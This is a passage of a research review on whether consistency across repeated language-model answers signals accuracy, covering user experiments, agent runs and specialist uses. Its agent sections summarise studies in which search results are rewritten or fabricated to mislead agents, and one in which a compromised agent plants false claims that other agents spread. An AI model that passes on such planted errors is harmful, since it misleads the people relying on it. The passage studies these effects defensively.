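- The main answer is the same, but one passage has more details.
- The main answer is the same, but the details differ.
- The details are the same, but one passage says more about some of them.
- Only the wording differs.

Differences in wording alone were the most common. The experiment used the first and last types.

In the experiment, 252 people from the US and UK answered the question "Which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science?" They then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, some giving the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others saying Germany. There were 14 different sequences of right and wrong passages, each read by 18 people. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the assistant's capacity on a seven-point scale. The first comprehension question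 asked for the main answer again. Only the United Kingdom counted as correct, so a reader who faithfully repeated a passage that said Germany got it wrong.

Participants who saw conflicting passages rated the assistant about 0.16 standard deviations lower. Lee and colleagues also report that conflict improved comprehension by about 0.13 standard deviations. The improvement was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

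The comprehension result is weaker than it looks. It appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. But passages conflict exactly when that share is a third, a half or two thirds, so a model with a separate term for each share cannot isolate the effect of conflict. Without the adjustment, people with conflicting passages scored about the same as people with consistent ones. This comparison seems fair, because half of the passages were correct in both groups.

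Lee and colleagues suggest that systems show one answer when a model is more than about 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. They advise against showing three because readers tended to follow the majority and may have skimmed. These are reasonable guesses, but the evidence comes from one question about Nobel prizes, which is not enough to set a threshold.

### Who changed their minds

The same experiment's counts of people who gave up their first answer are more useful evidence. The table covers people whose first answer conflicted with all or most of the passages.

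| Passages shown | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Two or three that agreed | 15 of 16 (94%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Three, with one dissenting | 11 of 16 (69%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

When the majority was wrong, a dissenting passage made people about 25 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer. But it also made them more likely to keep a wrong answer, by the same amount. Based on these numbers, disagreement made people rely less on the majority but didn't make them better at judging when to rely on it.

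The disagreement probably hurt these people on balance. If they had followed the majority as often as the others followed passages that agreed, about four more of them would have lost a right answer, but about nine more would have corrected a wrong one. The difference is partly because most people started out wrong, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose. The counts also leave out anyone who benefited from disagreement by starting out wrong and learning the right answer from a single dissenting passage.

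Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, and others said they chose the one that fitted what they already believed. None of these is a good test of truth when a language model has written both passages, although prior beliefs help if they are correct.

### Contradictions within one answer

Kim and colleagues followed their small study with a preregistered experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight yes/no or two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant called "Theta". The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. The replies varied in whether they included an explanation and links to sources.

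| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers were shown on their own, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, as a good display should, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the answer shown was wrong, 37% of people who opened a source ended up with the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. People chose whether to open a source, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

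The best display depends on how often the model is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, accuracy would have been about 72% with explanations alone and about 69% with sources alone. Under-reliance lowers accuracy more when the model is more accurate, because there are more right answers to reject.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it was consistent, and 73.2% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of giving an explanation.

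The contradictions came with three questions whose answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people rely too little on right answers. Spotting a contradiction within a paragraph is also a different task from comparing separate samples. A follow-up with Theta, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), again found that people relied less on inconsistent responses. The drop was larger among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

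### Highlights and confidence labels

Other displays mark the text to show uncertainty. Bo and colleagues tested one that highlights the words where a model's uncertainty was highest. They randomly assigned 400 people to see plain advice, highlighted advice, advice with a warning to verify it, or hints that left out the final answer. The tasks were logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimates of how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar.

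The three changes reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the warning improved people's decisions about when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people's impressions of the advice worse. Like the coloured words in RELIC's preliminary study, it marked uncertainty about wording rather than meaning. Showing disagreement in meaning might work better, but this experiment did not test that.

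*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that marks specific claims and relations between claims. A panel ranks doubtful passages, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. The tool scores individual claims using signals such as token probabilities, and does not compare repeated samples. Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, they could check five statements before passing the text to an imaginary teammate.

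On average, only 0.13 of the five statements participants checked with U-Lens were free of errors, compared with 1.75 with the simpler labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. But their verdicts on the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Since nearly all the statements they checked with U-Lens contained errors, most of their wrong verdicts must have been failures to identify a real error, even with a Wikipedia page available.

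Readers may also misunderstand what a confidence score means. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked. Readers could easily misread a label such as "90% agreement" in the same ways.

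Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with various confidence or source labels, or none. The labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show whether the labels helped anyone reject a false answer. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) has a similar limitation. It found that people preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, but the researchers had written the scores by hand and assumed they were reliable, whereas real consistency scores are often wrong.

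*FACTS&EVIDENCE*, the tool that checks claims against the web, reports the accuracy of its own verdicts, which does not measure how well people judge claims when they use it.

### Ten answers on one screen

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, built an interface that shows ten GPT-4 answers to the same question, sampled at temperature 1. One of its two versions gives similar sentences the same colour so that readers can compare them. Nineteen students and teaching staff used both versions and a display with a single answer, then rated their trust in the model. The number of answers had no significant effect on the ratings, though a study this small could easily miss an effect.

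One interview question asked which of three girls has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten samples in the published example began by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family, so someone who counted only the opening lines would have chosen Keira. Two of those eight then concluded that it was Clarissa without correcting their opening line. A participant who saw the conflicting answers sensibly concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

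Not everyone trusted the model less when its answers disagreed. One participant took the variety of answers about who invented the lightbulb as a sign that the model knew a lot. Readers can mistake alternative answers for a list of facts, especially when a question seems to allow several answers.

### Does agreement reassure people wrongly?

One objection to these displays is that they will make self-consistent errors more convincing, because readers may trust an answer more when they see it ten times than when they see it once.

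People find agreement reassuring. In the ChatGPT study by Kim and colleagues, some people became more confident after seeing the same answer several times. One of the participants who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn told Swoopes and colleagues that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the repetition suggested that the model was drawing on a reliable source or database. Jupiter is denser, so the reassurance did no harm, but the answers would have looked just as convincing if the model had been repeating a misconception.

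It is less clear that agreement makes people accept more wrong answers than they would have anyway. In the Nobel experiment, 16 people who had been right saw two or three passages that agreed on Germany, and 15 of them gave up their answer. But all three who saw only a single wrong passage also gave up theirs. Acceptance was already so high with one passage that more matching passages could hardly increase it.

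Experiments with several AI agents give stronger evidence that agreement influences people. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss questions with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents argued against the participant's opinion; in another, one argued against it and two supported it. On factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions faster and further, and raised confidence more by the middle of the discussion. When the two supporters switched sides one after the other, confidence rose later but stayed high, perhaps because the growing agreement felt like accumulating evidence.

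This comparison doesn't isolate unanimity, because the participants who faced one opponent also had two allies. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) varied the number of agents and found that groups shifted opinions more than fewer agents did, which suggests that the number of agents matters. Agents that argue back may also be more persuasive than a static list of samples. But some participants in Lee and Lee's study took repetitive agreement as coordinated pressure and resisted it.

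The designs differ in how much they can say about the objection:

| Study | People | Display | Compared with | Measured accuracy? | Included unanimous wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (RELIC) | 10 | Alternatives from 20 samples | Nothing | No | Not by design |
| Lee and colleagues | 252 | Two or three passages | One passage | Yes | Yes |
| Swoopes and colleagues | 19 | Ten answers | One answer | No | Not by design |
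| Lee and Lee | 127 | Three agents | Other patterns of agreement | No | Agents agreed, but nobody scored truth |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | Explanations and sources | Bare answer | Yes | No, one answer at a time |
| Bo and colleagues | 400 | Highlights, warnings or hints | Plain advice | Yes | No, one answer at a time |
| Mei and colleagues | 18 | Ranked doubtful claims | Sentence labels | Yes, for checked statements | No |
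| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 | Confidence or source labels | No label | No | No |

Only the Nobel experiment both measured accuracy and included unanimous wrong answers, but its participants were not allowed to look anything up. It therefore could not show whether people stop checking when they see agreement, which may be the main danger. The U-Lens interviews suggest that this danger is real. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the text without highlights. In a display based on consistency, the errors that a model repeats are the most likely to go unmarked.

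Experience may not correct misplaced trust quickly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people received feedback on an assistant that argued for wrong answers to science questions. After the assistant had made four errors in a row, it still persuaded them 61% of the time. These errors were on different questions, not in repeated answers to the same question, but a user of a consistency display would usually get no feedback.

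Relying more on unanimous answers is often reasonable, but whether it does harm depends on how many errors are unanimous and which answers people check. The earlier hypothetical model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with unanimous samples for 90% of its right answers. Without seeing the samples, someone who looks up a random half of the answers will catch about 100 of the 200 errors with 500 searches. If a display of the samples leads them to look up only the answers on which samples disagree, they will catch 160 errors with 240 searches when 20% of errors are unanimous. When 60% are unanimous, they will need only 160 searches but will catch only 80 errors, fewer than they would have caught without the display.

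## Consistency checks on agents and in specialist work

An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, often using tools such as a search engine. Its answer depends on what it searched for and which pages came back, as well as on its training. Repeated runs can therefore reach the same answer through different steps, and even runs that take the same steps can word the result differently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time, even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome, whether they take similar steps, and how much their costs vary.

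### Five runs and one faulty page

Suppose someone runs a research agent five times to find out when a museum opened. Four runs find the same local-history website, which wrongly gives 1936. The fifth finds a newspaper from the week of the opening and answers 1938. Agreement is 80%, and the discrete semantic entropy is only 0.50.

If the runs were independent and each had an 80% chance of choosing correctly between the two dates, a vote of four to one would favour 1936 by 64 to 1. But the four runs all repeat one page, so each date has only one page behind it, and the odds are even if the two pages are equally reliable. More runs won't help, because if the search engine keeps ranking the faulty page first, fifty runs will produce about forty votes for 1936.

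It therefore makes sense to group an agent's runs by source as well as by answer. Even pages at different web addresses may not be independent sources, since one site may have copied another. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests whether agents mistake connected pages for independent sources, using fabricated pages that refer to one another.

A second model may not help either, because it can find the same page. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) creates this situation by rewriting search results to support a chosen wrong answer. Every model that enters the same query gets the same altered results.

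Accurate pages can also mislead search agents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate pages that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and by 17.3 in the worst case.

Rewording the question for each run may bring up different pages, as it did in the retrieval tests by Ganesh and colleagues.

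### Agreement across repeated runs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts accuracy. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence. This closed collection largely excludes faulty web pages, so the results may be better than an agent would achieve on the open web.

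| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority vote of three runs | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting hardly helped. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that commit an agent to a wrong path, so its errors tend to repeat. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but it also withheld many correct answers. Out of 100 questions, Claude's three runs agreed on about 62, and about 54 of those answers were right. On the other 38, the majority answer was still right about 28 times, so the check withheld nearly three right answers for every wrong one. Some of this disagreement may have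 been about wording, because the agreement formula counts only identical answers.

Agreement between Gemini's answers was almost useless for judging whether they were correct, but agreement between its steps was informative. When its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 41.2% when they followed four or more. This could happen if Gemini often reached the same wrong answer through different steps.

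Hard questions probably cause both varied steps and wrong answers. On the easiest questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent steps shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Difficulty matters more for explaining the errors than for detecting them, since a user who doesn't know which questions are hard can still treat varied steps as a warning.

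The best measure of consistency for each model had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. Mehta picked these measures using the same questions, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Asking the models how confident they were worked less well. On a subset of 100 questions, their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 for three of the models, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency.

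*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that, in 1,140 runs, agents completed tasks correctly 90.2% of the time under conditions where the sequence of tools was stable and 61.2% of the time where it was less stable. Differences in how agents phrased a search or formatted a date did not predict failure.

Claude, the most accurate model, also had the most repetitive errors. About 61% of its wrong majority answers came on questions where its runs followed at most two sequences of actions, compared with 25% of Llama's. Claude's share is only about 20 questions, but it fits the earlier finding that stronger models repeat a larger proportion of their errors.

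On very hard tasks, an agent that succeeds once may fail when run again. *Unsatz* (2026) gave agents problems in scientific discovery. For two of the agents, a second run solved 70% of the problems the first run had solved and 6% of those it had not. A rule that accepted only results confirmed by a second run would have rejected at least 30% of the first runs' successes.

### What repeated runs cost

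On tasks of about five steps, three runs cost Mehta between $0.03 and $0.15 per question, three times as much as one run. The same models averaged between 10 and 82 steps per run on software repairs, so repeating those runs would normally cost much more. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) used 64 runs per question for most agents but only eight for a deep-research model because of the expense.

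A small number of runs also gives a very rough estimate. By Mehta's bound, three matching answers show with 95% confidence only that the agent's most common answer has a probability of at least 22%. Twenty matching answers raise that minimum to 70%. A user can save money on passage checks by sampling fewer passages or using a cheaper judging model, but most of the cost of checking an agent comes from the runs.

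### Research agents that cite sources

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, studied where differences between runs come from. Their agent repeatedly writes a search query, summarises what it finds and updates its conclusions. They made one of these operations random at one step and kept the rest deterministic, then measured how often two runs gave different answers.

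Randomness generally caused more disagreement between runs when it came early. With a temperature of 0.5 for summarising, two runs disagreed 58% of the time if the randomness came at the first step and 28% if it came at the third. But making an agent more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. The setting with 28% disagreement had an accuracy of 34%, while a setting with 59% disagreement, in which the first update was random, had an accuracy of 52%.

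Zhai and colleagues also cut the average variation by 22%, without losing accuracy, by imposing a fixed structure on the agent's output and combining several early search queries. This helps people who need reproducible reports, but it may make a consistency check less useful if some of the lost variation had been a sign of errors.

Long reports can differ far more than short answers. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep-research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times and compared each pair of reports using the overlap measure that Cherif applied to claims. The typical report had about 5,300 words and cited 79 web addresses. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things such as organisations and products, and just over 0.01 for citations, which means two typical reports would share only about two cited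 addresses.

Pykälä and Kaski did not measure accuracy, so these figures do not show that the reports were wrong. An open-ended prompt allows many good selections of material. Overlap was highest for hacking groups and geopolitical actors, which form fairly small sets, and near zero for security products and techniques. Low citation overlap can even be helpful, because agreement between two reports that use separate sources is better evidence for a claim than agreement among the four runs that found the museum website.

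### Choosing a response to a cyberattack

Consistency checks can also help decide whether an agent should act. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, built a system that recommends how to recover from a cyberattack. At each stage, a language model proposes three actions, such as isolating a server or blocking an address, and predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. If *Tᵢ* is the prediction for action *i*, *T̄* is the average prediction and *N* is the number of actions, the consistency score is

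*λ* = exp(−(0.9/*N*) Σ (*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²), summed over the *N* actions

The score is 1 when all the predictions match and approaches 0 as they spread out. If the score is above 0.9, the system recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise, it abstains and seeks feedback on that action, for example from an expert or a virtual copy of the network. It then adds the feedback to the prompt and generates new candidates.

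This cut-off is very strict. Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 give a score of 0.55, so the system would abstain, although Hammar and colleagues use them as an example of similar estimates. Even 10, 11 and 11 give only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three must match to pass, and matching predictions give no reason to prefer one action over another. The score also compares predicted outcomes instead of actions, so three useless actions will pass if the model predicts the same good outcome for all of them.

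The researchers set the cut-off using 100 cases in which the system would have chosen an action that did nothing to speed up recovery. They prove that at most 5% of such bad choices will pass, provided new cases resemble those 100. The share of recommended actions that are bad can still exceed 5%, because it also depends on how often the system chooses badly. If half of all good choices pass, about 4% of recommendations will be bad when 30% of the system's choices are bad, and about 29% when 80% are.

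On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. This difference can't be attributed to the consistency check alone, because the system also used a model fine-tuned for incident response and learned from feedback. A more informative test was to remove abstention, which raised the rate of bad actions from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Recovery time was measured in actions, so it excludes any delay while someone gathers the feedback.

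### Agents that read each other's answers

When several agents discuss a question, they can treat another agent's mistake as evidence. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with six agents based on three models. The agents answered 1,317 trivia and misconception questions over five rounds, and from the second round on, each could read answers from some or all of the others.

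Without interference, the share of false claims stayed at about 0.6%. When one compromised agent inserted false claims in the first round, the share rose from 8.2% to 14.6% by the fifth. It rose from 8.9% to 16.4% when the program that verified claims was biased towards accepting false ones. Errors spread least when the agents formed a ring and most when a few well-connected agents passed information to the rest. The experiment shows that planted errors can spread, but it found no evidence that ordinary discussion makes errors multiply.

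Some of Jamshidi's results conflict, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The rise from 8.9% to 16.4% is an increase of 84%, but the reported amplification factor for the same attack is 1.45, an increase of 45%. Another table gives the share of false claims without interference as 1.8%. The token counts are also puzzling. Six agents used six times as many tokens as one agent, although five rounds of answers should have required many more. Using six agents raised accuracy only from 80.0% to 81.2%.

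One defence gave unreliable agents less influence, checked claims against outside evidence and excluded the worst agents. It cut the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. Checking claims against outside evidence alone cut the share to 8.9%, the largest improvement from any single part.

Agents that have read each other's answers may agree because they copied the same mistake, so six matching final answers could amount to one piece of evidence. A user who wants to check consistency should save each agent's answer before the discussion starts. Those first answers can still share errors, because even separately trained models often make the same mistakes, but the agents haven't copied those errors from one another.

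### Bridges, banks and other specialist cases

In *Case study on detecting LLM hallucinations based on self-consistency across multiple responses*, Kobayashi, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) tested a consistency check on answers meant to support road-bridge inspections and emergency investigations after disasters. They compared repeated answers using Sentence-BERT, a model that measures how similar sentences are, and an NLI model. They conclude that, under their study's conditions, the method may be able to detect differences in technical terms and numbers, contradictions and irrelevant content. It can't detect a false statement that appears in every answer.

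An inspector would still have to interpret the warnings. Two answers may both be right if they only use different terms for the same kind of damage, but not if they give different crack widths. The case study is evidence that a consistency check can detect such differences in engineering text, but an inspection agency would also need to know how many dangerous errors the check misses and how many correct answers it flags.

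In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), Pesaranghader and Li of the Canadian bank CIBC propose a system for extracting data from financial documents such as loan applications. One of its checks would flag a model that gives a company's quarterly profit as $3.7 billion when asked one way and $4.1 billion when asked another. Their case study describes how the parts would fit together and lists expected benefits, including fewer hallucinations, but it reports no measurements of these benefits and offers no evidence that the system works.

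Results from one specialist field may not carry over to another, or even to other questions in the same field. In the medical tests described at the start, the share of unanimous answers that were wrong varied widely between benchmarks. A hospital or bridge authority that wants to rely on agreement would therefore need to test the model it plans to deploy on its own questions and measure how often unanimous answers are wrong.
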